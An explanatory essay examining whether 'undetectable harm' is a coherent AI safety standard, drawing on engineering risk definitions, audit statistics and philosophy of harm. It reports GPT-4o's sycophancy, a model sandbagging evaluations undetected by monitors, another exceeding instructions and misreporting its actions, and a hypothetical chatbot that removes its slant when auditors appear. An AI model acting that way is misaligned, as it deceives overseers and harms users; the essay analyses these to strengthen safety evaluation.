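# Is "undetectable harm" a coherent safety standard for deploying AI?

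## What the standard says, and four ways to read it

A common way to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe enough to release is to look for harm and go ahead if none turns up. Rules of this kind are *detection-relative standards*, because the verdict of safety depends on what some detector finds, or could find. A *detector* is any procedure for checking whether harm is present, such as a laboratory test, a monitor on live traffic, an audit, a population study or a court inquiry. No authority is known to use "undetectable harm" as its official definition of safety. The phrase is shorthand for a set of related rules and habits, and people who rely on them can mean quite different things.

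OpenAI made a decision of this sort in April 2025, after running its usual checks on an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test (a trial that compares a new version with the old one) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results despite the testers' unease, and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. The update had made the model more inclined to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. On Monday the company began restoring the previous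 version.

### What engineers mean by "safe"

Engineers normally use "safe" to mean that the risk of harm is acceptably low, not that nothing bad can happen. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard on safety, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clarifying Chinese safety vocabulary, places a large family of engineering standards in the same tradition. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) applies almost the same definition to AI, describing safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". In aviation, an international manual quoted in training material from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, describes safety as a state in which risks are down to an acceptable level and under control.

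Habli builds risk into the definition because people can rarely avoid harm completely. A brake that fails once in a billion stops may count as safe and one that fails once in a thousand will not, though either can kill. Habli treats where to draw the line as a social question, and thinks the people who bear the risk, or their representatives, should have a part in deciding it. No one can be certain that a system is on the right side of the line, so an engineer can only offer a degree of confidence, with the assumptions stated. Some risk remains after all the planned precautions, and SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences, includes in this "residual risk" the dangers that people accepted knowingly, misjudged or never recognised. So the ordinary engineering definition already leaves room for harm that no one has noticed.

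One dissenting paper, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters. It treats a safety claim as a claim that the system will not cause a loss in any foreseen state of the system and its surroundings. The aim is then to eliminate losses, and a tolerable probability of loss is not enough. Evidence can refute such a safety claim but can never establish it absolutely.

*Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (Möller, Hansson and Peterson, 2006) draws two distinctions, which *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) summarises for machine learning. Absolute safety means zero risk, while relative safety means that someone has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Objective safety does not depend on anyone's point of view, while subjective safety means that someone perceives a system as safe.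 The two distinctions are independent, so a passenger can wrongly believe that a flight carries no risk, or can fear a flight whose risk is acceptably low.

Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* attributes a good deal of misunderstanding between experts and the public to the first distinction, since in everyday speech "safe" often means certainty that no harm will come. But everyday usage varies. Boholm, Möller and Hansson studied it in 2015, and their abstract, reprinted in barfblog's *The trouble with meanings of risk, safety and security* (2015), reports that people often use "safe" in the comparative, which fits badly with an all-or-nothing concept.

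A detector's result falls between objective and subjective safety. It is more than an opinion, because other people can repeat the test, but it still depends on the instrument. This fits Möller's (2005) argument in *Analysing Safety* that strictly objective safety is out of reach, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate made with incomplete knowledge. The best substitute, Möller argues, is an intersubjective concept of safety, one that rests on knowledge people can share.

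In this tradition, a system counts as less safe when its risks are less well understood. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, imagined a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and a calculation showing that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars for each life saved. Hansson argued that a good engineer would still include the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong. A standard based on detection can have the opposite effect, because more systems will pass if the detector is less sensitive.

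### The quarrel over "AI safety"

AI researchers also disagree about which harms the word "safety" should cover. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest answer, that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They contrast this with two habits in the field, reserving the word for catastrophes caused by future systems and treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. On their view, bias, misinformation and privacy breaches are safety problems as much as bioterrorism is.

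Other definitions refer to the developer's intent. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) defines AI safety as ensuring that systems work as intended throughout their lives while preventing harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as a system's property of avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to equating safety with meeting the developer's intent, because what the developer intends may itself be harmful. For example, a developer might intend a recommender system to keep teenagers scrolling all night.

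The disagreement matters here because people build tests for the harms they have in mind. The safety evaluations that could block an OpenAI launch in April 2025 looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, but sycophancy can cause harm without a malicious user. A company that had counted sycophancy as a safety problem from the start would probably have had a test for it.

### What a detector can miss

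Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day. Auditors draw 1,000 of them at random and run a classifier that catches four in five harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one. If one conversation in a hundred is harmful, the sample will contain about ten harmful ones, and the classifier will flag about eight. The ones it misses are *false negatives*, cases where harm is present but the detector reports none. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a detector reports harm when harm is present. For a single harmful conversation, this classifier's sensitivity is 80 per cent.

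Machine-learning researchers call the same quantity recall. Vonderhaar and colleagues explain why accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute. A classifier that passed every conversation in this example would be right 99 times in 100 but catch nothing.

The audit as a whole has a sensitivity too, and it depends on how common the harm is. At one harmful conversation in a hundred, the audit is almost certain to flag something. At one in 10,000, the chance that it flags anything at all is

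1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.08

so on about 92 days in 100 the auditors would report a clean sample, while the chatbot went on holding a hundred harmful conversations a day. The *detection limit* is the smallest amount or rate of harm that a detector can reliably tell from none. If "reliably" means 95 times in 100, the limit of this audit is about one conversation in 270, or some 3,700 a day.

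"Undetectable" is therefore an incomplete description until someone specifies by which detector, when and with what resources. It also differs from "undetected", which means only that nobody has found the harm so far. GPT-4o's sycophancy was undetected on the Friday of the rollout, but two days of watching real use were enough to find it.

Harm can also be undetectable with today's means, when no available detector would pick it up but a later one might. OpenAI found something close to this when testing GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors detecting it. The behaviour was undetectable to those monitors at that date, but a different detector might have caught it.

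"Undetectable" can also mean undetectable at acceptable cost. The auditors above could detect harm at a rate of one in 10,000 by reading all million conversations, but if nobody will pay for that, the harm is undetectable in this sense. Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) describes this kind of knowledge, which people could obtain in principle but may find intractable to gather in practice.

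Harm is undetectable in principle if no method could ever detect it, no matter how late the method is used or how much it costs. Whether something like that could count as harm depends on what harm is, which philosophers disagree about.

### The four readings

The readings of the standard differ when a detector reports nothing. When it reports serious harm, that finding counts against release on every reading. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done.

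On the *constitutive reading*, being safe just means having no harm that the detector can find. A company that defined a safe model as one that passes its launch tests would have to call the April 2025 update safe on launch day, whatever it did to users. Some definitions come close to this. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of safety and listed among those in use "empirical measures, such as miles driven without accident". In *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond propose audits with which developers could prove a system "free from known harms" and then use it without worrying about liability. But they also want audits to measure potential harms, so they don't hold the constitutive reading.

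Current rules do not adopt this standard either. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that nine of twelve published company policies set capability thresholds. These are levels of skill, in biology or hacking for instance, at which a model would need stronger safeguards. The tests behind these policies look for the ability to enable severe harm rather than for harm itself. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In the passages METR quotes, neither text equates safety with a clean test result.

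Critics charge that practice amounts to something similar. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that the frameworks enforce boundaries that developers set for themselves, and that a company can meet every requirement of its framework while its system remains unsafe. The constitutive reading is a reconstruction, not a position that anyone openly defends for AI.

On the *evidential reading*, the one people actually state, finding no harm is evidence, of some strength, that a system is safe, though the system may still be unsafe. OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-6 Astra. Its staff had seen no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and they took this to indicate that the risk of it evading their monitors might be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. *Safety cases* also rely on this reading. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by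 evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In aviation or nuclear power, the argument can use design verification and formal proof. For AI, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), developers more often infer safety from a comparison ("no worse than baseline") or from proxy measures such as expert consensus and risk scores, which makes the argument inductive.

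On the *permission reading*, the standard is a rule about who has to act and makes no claim about safety. A developer may deploy a system until someone detects harm. For example, a developer that can't test for manipulation before launch could ban it in the terms of service, release the model and wait for reports of abuse. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) defended roughly this approach for OpenAI, arguing that the risk of persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the magazine that downgrading deception was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming.

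Whether this reading fits a company's policy can depend on small differences in wording. In the versions METR collected, Amazon promises safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold, so its duty begins only once the crossing is demonstrated. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that *reaches* its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and describes its tests as designed to detect the crossing. Read literally, deploying a model whose crossing every test missed would breach OpenAI's policy but not Amazon's. It would be unfair to judge Amazon's position by one clause, because Amazon also commits to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing, and METR counts it among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment. The permission reading of its policy is also a reconstruction. OpenAI moved further from that reading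 after the sycophancy episode, when it promised to block launches based on testers' qualitative judgements even where the A/B tests looked good.

On the *threshold reading*, harm below the detection limit is too small to matter. A developer reasons this way if it compares the error rates of an old and a new model on 1,000 prompts, finds no detectable difference, and treats the two as equally safe. In Varshney's paper, an undesired outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. But that threshold marks what is serious "in some human sense", and the definition doesn't tie it to what a test can detect. The threshold reading adds the assumption that the threshold for serious harm is the same as the detection limit, so it is again a reconstruction. For the audit of the million conversations, this reading would mean treating up to about 3,700 harmful conversations a day as none.

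## Can there be harm that nobody can detect?

Whether harm can be undetectable depends on what harm is. *Death* (Nagel, 1970) describes a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back while treating him politely to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it. Many people feel that his life is going worse than he thinks. Others would say that what you don't know can't hurt you.

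An AI system could put someone in a similar position. Suppose Ana has two job offers and asks a chatbot which to take. One employer pays the chatbot's developer for referrals, so the chatbot plays down the other offer, which has a higher salary and would have suited her better. Ana takes the worse job, likes it well enough and never learns that the advice was slanted.

### Three accounts of harm

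On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which applies the account to AI, describes it as the most widely accepted definition of harm. The definition does not require detection, so the advice harmed Ana even if nobody ever finds out that it left her worse off. Applying the account to Nagel's man also requires a theory of what makes a life go well. The betrayal harmed him if having loyal friends is good for him in itself, but not if only his feelings matter.

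The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg analysed harm as the invasion of an interest. A person has *welfare interests* in things she needs whatever else she wants, such as health and a basic income. She also has ulterior goals, such as writing a good novel or raising a family. Someone can invade her interests without her knowing. A libel that spreads among people whose respect she values sets back her interest in a good reputation, even if she never hears of it. The betrayal harms Nagel's man in the same way if he has an interest in real friendship as well as in the feeling of it. Feinberg's account overlaps with the counterfactual account, which compares how a person's interests stand with how they would otherwise have stood. *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm* (Purshouse, 2016) credits him with the best-known version of the counterfactual account.

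On *experiential* accounts, only effects on a person's experience can harm her, so the betrayal does not harm Nagel's man if it never changes his experience. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) defends an experiential account that also measures harm by comparison, setting a person's whole actual life against the whole life she would have had. On this account too, the advice harmed Ana if the other job would have given her more enjoyable days, even though she lives only one of the two lives and cannot compare them. All three accounts therefore allow harm that the victim never notices, but they disagree about whether something can harm her without making any difference to her experience.

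### Worse off than what?

The comparison needs a baseline. If the chatbot had just failed to mention the better offer, it is unclear whether it would have harmed Ana or only failed to help her. *Counterfactual harm* deals with this by measuring harm against a chosen default action, which here might be honest advice.

Pre-emption is harder to deal with. Suppose every other chatbot Ana might have asked would have slanted its advice the same way. She would have ended up in the worse job regardless, so on the simple account the chatbot she used did her no harm. Hanna's *Harm* defends the account against such cases, and de Villiers-Botha's *Harm* (2017) argues that the defence fails. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a definition meant for autonomous systems, based on what actually caused the outcome and how the outcome's value compares with a default. On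 an approach like theirs, the chatbot can have harmed Ana even though a rival would have done the same.

Even with an agreed baseline, an outside instrument can miss the harm. For example, researchers might randomly give job-seekers either honest or slanted advice and find a year later that 60 per cent of each group like their jobs. This could happen if the slant had no effect, but also if it kept 40 per cent of users from jobs they would have liked and led another 40 per cent to jobs they like but would not otherwise have taken. A larger trial would not show which happened, because no user receives both kinds of advice, though more information about each person might narrow the range of possible effects.

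An auditor could instead estimate what the AI system expects its advice to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a *counterfactual harm gap*, which is how much better the system expects things would have gone had it taken the default decision, and which cannot be negative. The paper proves that a system's outward behaviour sets bounds on this gap, and that the same evidence cannot support narrower ones. An auditor can therefore learn roughly how much harm the system believes it causes, though that belief may be wrong.

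Safety engineers also have to decide which kinds of loss to look for. Traditionally, they have dealt with physical harm to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) proposes adding psychological harm for AI, but not systemic harm, because systemic harm raises practical problems that current safety methods cannot solve. Ana would probably fall outside even this wider scope, since she is neither injured nor distressed. The paper excludes systemic harm because of what engineers can manage, so its argument doesn't settle whether the harms outside the scope are real or how serious they are.

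### The argument from experience

The saying that what you don't know can't hurt you can be turned into an argument against undetectable harm:

1. To harm someone is to make her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. Nothing makes a person worse off unless it affects her experiences.
3. A person can detect any effect on her experiences.
4. So what makes no detectable difference to anyone harms no one.

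Bramble's second step is that something must "touch" a person's experience in order to harm her. This is known as the *experience requirement*, a name that comes from the philosopher James Griffin. This step matters most, because without it the betrayal of Nagel's man could harm him directly. Bramble finds the requirement intuitive but recognises that many philosophers do not, and so offers them an argument. If something could harm a person without affecting her experiences, it could harm her even after her death. But nothing can benefit or harm the dead. So nothing can harm a person without affecting her experiences.

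To support the claim that the dead cannot be benefited or harmed, Bramble points to Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, whose work became famous only after they died. If posthumous success could benefit them, their lives would be less unfortunate than they seem, which Bramble thinks is wrong. Bramble concedes that the examples are not decisive, since posthumous fame might benefit someone slightly and still leave the life a sad one, but sees no principled reason why the benefit should always be slight. Heathwood's impression, in *Posthumous Harm* (2025), is that most people would probably agree that the dead cannot be benefited or harmed. Nagel rejects the claim and argues that breaking a promise made to a dying man injures him after he is dead.

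One can also agree that the dead are beyond harm but deny that this tells us anything about the living. Bramble challenges anyone who holds this view to explain why death should matter if experience doesn't. L. W. Sumner's theory of well-being, which Hawkins (2016) describes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, suggests an answer. Sumner holds that well-being is authentic happiness, which must not depend on false information or on values that are not really the person's own. On this theory, Nagel's man is worse off than he thinks because his happiness depends on a false belief about his friends, whereas a dead man has no happiness that a false belief could make inauthentic. The answer is incomplete, since people are sometimes happy because of what they expect to happen after they die, but it does explain why death could matter without relying on the experience requirement.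 *Death does not harm the one who dies* also argues that Nagel's analogy between betrayal and death fails. If it does, one could hold that betrayal harms the living even though nothing harms the dead.

Nagel objects more directly to the experience requirement. People suffer when they discover a betrayal, and the natural explanation is that they have learned of something that was already bad for them. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it causes suffering, it would be hard to explain why the discovery is so painful.

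In Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, the best-known thought experiment on the subject, a user floats in a tank and has any experiences she likes, believing them to be real. Nozick expected most people to refuse the machine, which would suggest that they care about more than experience. Hawkins thinks the example proves less than is often assumed, because people might refuse for reasons unrelated to their own good, such as fear of a malfunction, a preference for the life they already have, or a wish to know what becomes of the people they love.

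Hawkins prefers a version based on an idea of Roger Crisp's. Molly lives happily to 100 in the real world. Her twin, Polly, spends those 100 years in the machine, with experiences identical to Molly's at every moment. The reader need not choose anything, only judge whether Molly's life went better. Anyone who thinks it did, and that Polly's captors harmed her by putting her in the machine, rejects the experience requirement.

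Hawkins also distinguishes two explanations of what Polly is missing. It may be that the things she wanted never happened, such as visiting Japan, or that she doesn't know the truth about her life. The difference matters for AI advice. Suppose the chatbot had deceived Ana into taking a job exactly as good as the other one. If she wanted nothing more than a job that good, then on the first explanation she has lost nothing. On the second, not knowing how she came to choose it could itself make her life worse.

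The experience requirement may survive these objections, since they rest on intuitions that its defenders do not share. But the argument also needs the claim that a person can detect any effect on her experiences, which is much harder to defend. This claim is most plausible for sharp pain. The philosopher Crispin Wright, whose work is the subject of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, treats people's judgements about their own pain as infallible. The claim is less plausible for duller discomfort. Bramble borrows an example from Daniel Haybron, in which a refrigerator whines for so long that its owner stops noticing it. When the compressor cuts out, the owner notices the silence, then a headache, and realises that the noise had been unpleasant all along. Bramble needs this gap between having an experience and being aware of it to help explain how all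 pleasures could have something in common that people fail to notice. So the most developed defence of the experience requirement also gives a reason to reject the claim that people can detect every effect on their experiences.

### Three detectors

The argument is appealing partly because "detectable" can mean detectable by the victim, by an outside instrument, or by an ideal observer who has all the facts.

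These can give different results for the same case. Nagel's man is unaware of the betrayal, but his friends know about it and a private investigator could probably uncover it in a week. In another of Nagel's cases, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant. A satisfaction survey would show nothing wrong with him, although most people would regard the injury as a catastrophe for him. The users who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B test gave the same limited kind of evidence as such a survey. An auditor could expose the slant in Ana's advice by asking the chatbot her question thousands of times, with and without the paying employer among the options. That would show that the advice was biased but not how her life would have gone in the other job, which an ideal observer would also know.

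The experience requirement holds that something harms a person only if it affects her mind. Even if this is true, and she could notice every such effect, a company's classifier might still miss some of them. Release decisions depend on outside instruments like this classifier, and the experience requirement gives no reason to trust them.

The conclusion is much safer with an ideal observer. If someone who knew every fact could find no difference to anyone, it is hard to see what the harm could be. An odd case remains if the better employer would have filled the post by a truly random draw. There may then be no fact about whether Ana would have got the job, and even an observer who knew every fact could say only that she lost a chance of it. But nobody has access to an ideal observer, so no developer could ever have a clean result from one.

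### Could a detector's verdict settle what counts as harm?

On the constitutive reading, being safe consists in having no harm that the detector can find. This might still be defensible if harm were like colour. Many philosophers think that for a tomato to be red is for it to look red to normal people in good light. Properties that depend on observers in this way are called *response-dependent*. The question of whether a property depends on responses to it goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts. Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. The constitutive reading is like Euthyphro's view, since it holds that a system is safe because the detector can find no harm in it.

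Response-dependent theories of value are respectable, and *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) counts among them theories that appeal to divine commands and to ideal observers. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defined a value as something we would be disposed to value "under ideal conditions". That qualification is a problem for the constitutive reading, because two weeks of pre-release testing are not ideal conditions for judging harm. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* points out that philosophers attracted to such theories rarely count all our actual responses, and instead privilege some of them. If some responses have more authority than others, an ordinary test can be wrong about harm.

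King's *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory* distinguishes theories about how observers *would* respond from theories about which response is *fitting*. The second kind supports the constitutive reading even less. If harm is whatever merits concern, a test may raise no concern even when concern is merited.

The constitutive reading has a better chance with Wright's account of colour, because that account relies on ordinary observers. The judge needs normal eyesight, attention, a grasp of colour words and decent light, such as the light outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer's day. Wright holds that judgements made in these conditions settle the facts only if, among other things, the conditions are not described as "whatever it takes to get the right answer" and the description does not assume any of the facts in question. It must also be possible to know, just from understanding the concept,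 that judgements made in these conditions will match the facts. Colour meets these requirements but shape does not, because measurement can overrule even a careful look. A surface may look square to everyone until someone measures it and finds that it isn't.

Harm is more like shape in that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. Better evidence can show that a system was unsafe even though it passed its launch test, as happened with the GPT-4o update. The sensible conclusion is that the test missed something, not that the system was safe until someone noticed the harm.

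Wright found a further difficulty with moral judgements that also applies to harm. His example is the judgement that a remark of Jones's was "culpably insensitive". A reliable judge would need to know the facts, think clearly and have sound moral sensibilities, but we can't specify those sensibilities without already having some idea of which remarks are culpably insensitive. Developers face the same difficulty when they choose people to label training examples for a classifier of harmful conversations. They want labellers with good judgement about harm, so their choice already assumes that some conversations are harmful, whatever the finished classifier outputs. Wright concludes that moral qualities fit neither the model of colour nor that of shape, so harm is only partly comparable to shape.

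A puzzle about chameleons raises another problem for the constitutive reading. A red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer has to turn on the light to judge its colour, and when the light comes on, the chameleon turns green. If its colour is whatever an observer would see in good light, then it was green in the dark, when in fact it was red. Wright restricts the definition so that the observer's judgement settles the colour only while the light is on, which leaves open what colour the chameleon is in the dark. The same restriction would let the constitutive reading accommodate AI systems that behave differently under test, but it would define safety only while the test is running.

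## Does the definition hold together?

Stated exactly, the constitutive reading is:

*System S is safe relative to detector D and time t if and only if D would find no harm from S by t.*

Suppose S is the chatbot that holds a million conversations a day, D is the audit that samples 1,000 of them, and t is the end of the chatbot's first day. The chatbot is then safe, relative to that audit and date, if the auditors would flag nothing. But because the sampling is random, the same chatbot could pass with one sample and fail with another. A careful version would count the chatbot as unsafe if the audit had at least, say, a 95 per cent chance of flagging something.

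The word "would" extends the definition to systems that nobody has examined. Rudolf Carnap met a similar problem when he tried to define "soluble". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), his rule was that if a thing is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule leaves open whether a sugar lump that is never put into water is soluble. A definition of safety of the same form would leave every unexamined system unclassified, so the constitutive reading has to depend on what D *would* find if it examined S.

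"Find" is ambiguous. In ordinary English, the detector D can find harm only if the harm exists. On this modest version, whether there is harm doesn't depend on D, and only safety does. A bolder version replaces "find" with "report" and adds that harm is nothing more than what D reports.

Both versions have odd results. On the modest version, a system can be safe and still hurt people. The engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Ladkin quotes, instead defines safety as "freedom from accidents or losses". She leaves it to people to stipulate which losses count, but her definition doesn't mention detection. On the bold version, false alarms are impossible. A soup recipe is harmful if a faulty monitor flags it as instructions for a bomb.

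### Detectors that disagree

An audit that searched transcripts for abuse would pass the chatbot that steered Ana into the worse job. An audit that asked her question with and without the paying employer among the options would not. This suggests an argument against any definition that leaves out the "relative to D":

1. A system is safe if and only if a detector would find no harm from it.
2. One detector can find harm in a system where another finds none.
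3. So the same system can be both safe and unsafe.
4. Nothing is both safe and unsafe at the same time.
5. So the definition in step 1 is wrong.

This argument goes back at least to Plato's *Euthyphro*. In the translation published by the Perseus digital library, Euthyphro proposes that what is dear to the gods is holy, and Socrates replies that the gods disagree. Euthyphro's prosecution of his own father might please Zeus but be hateful to Cronus and Uranus, which would make it both holy and unholy. They amend the definition so that only what *all* the gods love is holy. With the same amendment here, a system would be safe only if no detector would find harm in it. Cryptographers use definitions of roughly this form, but they restrict them to a precisely described class of attackers. Without a restriction, the amended definition covers every detector that anyone could ever build, and it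 comes close to requiring no harm at all.

Adding "relative to D" removes the contradiction more simply. Ana's chatbot is safe relative to the abuse search and unsafe relative to the comparison audit, and both statements can be true. Physicists made a similar change when they learned from Einstein that two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference. But Boghossian argues in *Three Kinds of Relativism* that this change does not work for morality. "Slavery is wrong" condemns slavery, but a slaveholder could agree that "slavery is wrong relative to moral code M", because that only describes what follows from M.

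The relative statements about the chatbot have the same weakness. A developer who wants to release it and a regulator who wants to stop it can accept both statements and still disagree about the release. Detectors also differ from frames of reference in physics, where no frame is privileged. People routinely rank detectors, and anyone worried about slanted advice would prefer the comparison audit.

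Defenders of the definition might point to table manners, which really are relative. *The Maze of Moral Relativism* (Boghossian, 2011) argues that a guest ought to slurp noodles in Xi'an and ought not to at Buckingham Palace, but only because of a norm that holds in both places, that other things being equal we ought not to offend our hosts. A regulator could likewise add one fixed norm, that developers may release a system only if it passes a designated detector. That rule is workable, but someone has to choose the detector, and the natural reason for choosing one is that it finds harm well, which assumes that harm exists whether or not a detector finds it. If the regulator chose for convenience instead, as a country might choose which side of the road to drive on, a pass would give users no reason to expect that they won't get hurt.

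### Weaker detectors

Suppose detector D2 is weaker than D1, in the sense that D2 would find harm only in systems where D1 would find it too. Then:

1. Every system that is safe relative to D1 is also safe relative to D2.
2. If D2 misses harm in some systems where D1 would find it, those systems are safe relative to D2 but not relative to D1.
3. A detector that never reports anything is at least as weak as any other.
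4. So relative to a detector that never reports anything, every system is safe.

Let H(D) be the set of systems in which D would find harm by time t. All other systems are safe relative to D. If H(D2) is a subset of H(D1), every system that is safe relative to D1 is also safe relative to D2. If H(D) is empty, every system is safe relative to D. If findings are never withdrawn, an earlier t allows fewer findings, so more systems count as safe. For example, a monitor that watches only live traffic would find no harm in any system before its release.

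If the chatbot's auditors cut their daily sample from 1,000 conversations to 100, the audit's detection limit rises from one harmful conversation in 270 to about one in 27. The chatbot hasn't changed, but it could now hold nearly 37,000 harmful conversations a day, instead of 3,700, and still be safe relative to the audit. The developer has saved money on auditors and has a reason not to look any harder.

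A defender could answer that the standard applies only when there is a detector, so an untested system is neither safe nor unsafe. This resolves the extreme case of no testing, but not the case of a reduced sample, because a test with a reduced sample is still a detector and the standard still applies.

Requiring a minimum sensitivity would deal with both problems, but the requirement makes sense only on the modest version of the definition. On the bold version, there is no harm beyond what the detector reports, so no detector can miss any and the requirement excludes nothing. On the modest version, the reason to require sensitivity is that people care about the harm itself. A defender who accepts the requirement has agreed that a pass from a poor detector does not make a system safe, and must then explain why the harm that a good detector misses should be treated differently.

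### Which explains which?

On the constitutive reading, a system is safe because the detector finds nothing, much as Euthyphro thinks that acts are holy because the gods love them. A version of Socrates' best-known argument against Euthyphro applies here:

1. When a good detector finds nothing, that is at least partly because the system is safe.
2. If being safe were the same thing as the detector's finding nothing, the detector would find nothing because it finds nothing.
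3. Nothing explains itself.
4. So being safe is not the same thing as the detector's finding nothing.

Socrates gets Euthyphro to agree that the gods love what is holy because it is holy. But a thing is dear to the gods because they love it, just as a thing is a carried thing because someone carries it. If "holy" and "dear to the gods" meant the same thing, they could replace each other, and the gods would love things because they love them. Socrates complains that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to holiness, that the gods love it, without explaining what holiness is.

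A defender of the constitutive reading can reject step 1. Miller's *Euthyphro Dilemma* describes two ways to read a claim that something is good if and only if suitable people respond to it in a certain way. On a "detectivist" reading, they respond that way because the thing is good, while on a "projectivist" reading, it is good because they respond that way. The constitutive reading is projectivist about safety, so its defender will say that step 1 gets the order of explanation backwards.

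The defender then has to explain why the detector gives the verdicts it does. Miller sets out the same difficulty for the view that God's commands make acts right or wrong. Either God commands for no reason, in which case morality is arbitrary, or God has reasons, in which case critics argue that those reasons make acts right and the commands add nothing. Test designers do have reasons. They include a question about nerve agents because a helpful answer could get someone killed, and that danger would exist even if they left the question out.

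A believer in divine commands can reply that the reasons often conflict and that a command is needed to settle the matter. Similarly, a review board that weighs a medical chatbot's benefits against its errors may find several defensible places to draw the line, and its decision may settle whether the chatbot counts as safe. This reply has some force, because engineers define safety by tolerable risk, and what people will tolerate is partly a social choice. But it supports the authority of the board, which decides what to tolerate. The detector only gives the board an estimate to weigh, and that estimate can be wrong.

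Even a detector that never made a mistake would not show that the constitutive reading is right. Crispin Wright's account of colour includes a further condition, that judgements settle the facts only if nothing else explains why the two agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with pain. On Wright's view, people's judgements about their own pain always match the facts because those judgements are infallible, not because judging that it hurts makes it hurt. If a harm detector's results always matched the facts, the obvious explanation would be that somebody had built it well.

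### When examination changes the system

The word "would" causes trouble of its own:

1. By the definition, a system is safe if the detector would find no harm on examining it.
2. Examining a system can change how it behaves.
3. So a system could cause harm whenever nobody is examining it and none when somebody is.
4. By the definition, that system is safe.

Philosophers know this problem from the study of *dispositions*, tendencies such as fragility or solubility. For a long time most of them thought that a fragile thing is one that would break if struck. C. B. Martin's counterexample is a machine called an electro-fink, which is connected to an electrical wire. One version makes a live wire dead the moment a conductor touches it. Until then the wire is live, meaning it is disposed to pass a current when touched, but it would not pass one if touched. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*,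 calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as it was tested.

In Lewis's example, a sorcerer resolves that if anything ever strikes a certain fragile glass, he will cast a spell to make it unbreakable. The glass would not break if struck, but Lewis holds that it is still as fragile as the other glasses from its production line, because it is an exact duplicate of them and exact duplicates have the same dispositions. The company behind Ana's chatbot could do something similar by watching for auditors' accounts and removing the slant whenever one logs in. Its chatbot would then be safe relative to the audit, while an identical chatbot from a company that didn't watch for auditors would be unsafe, even though both give ordinary users the same advice.

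One objection is that the company needs time to notice the auditors, who could catch the slant in the first minute. Lewis answers a similar objection by pointing out that many dispositions take time to operate. A circuit-breaker doesn't act instantly, but it can cut the current before it kills anyone. Similarly, a company that took an hour to spot the auditors could still hide a harm that builds up over weeks, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot.

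Martin's machine can also be set to make a dead wire live when something touches it. Similarly, testers who train a model on dangerous material to see what it might be capable of could give it a skill it did not have before. The definition would then count a harmless model as unsafe.

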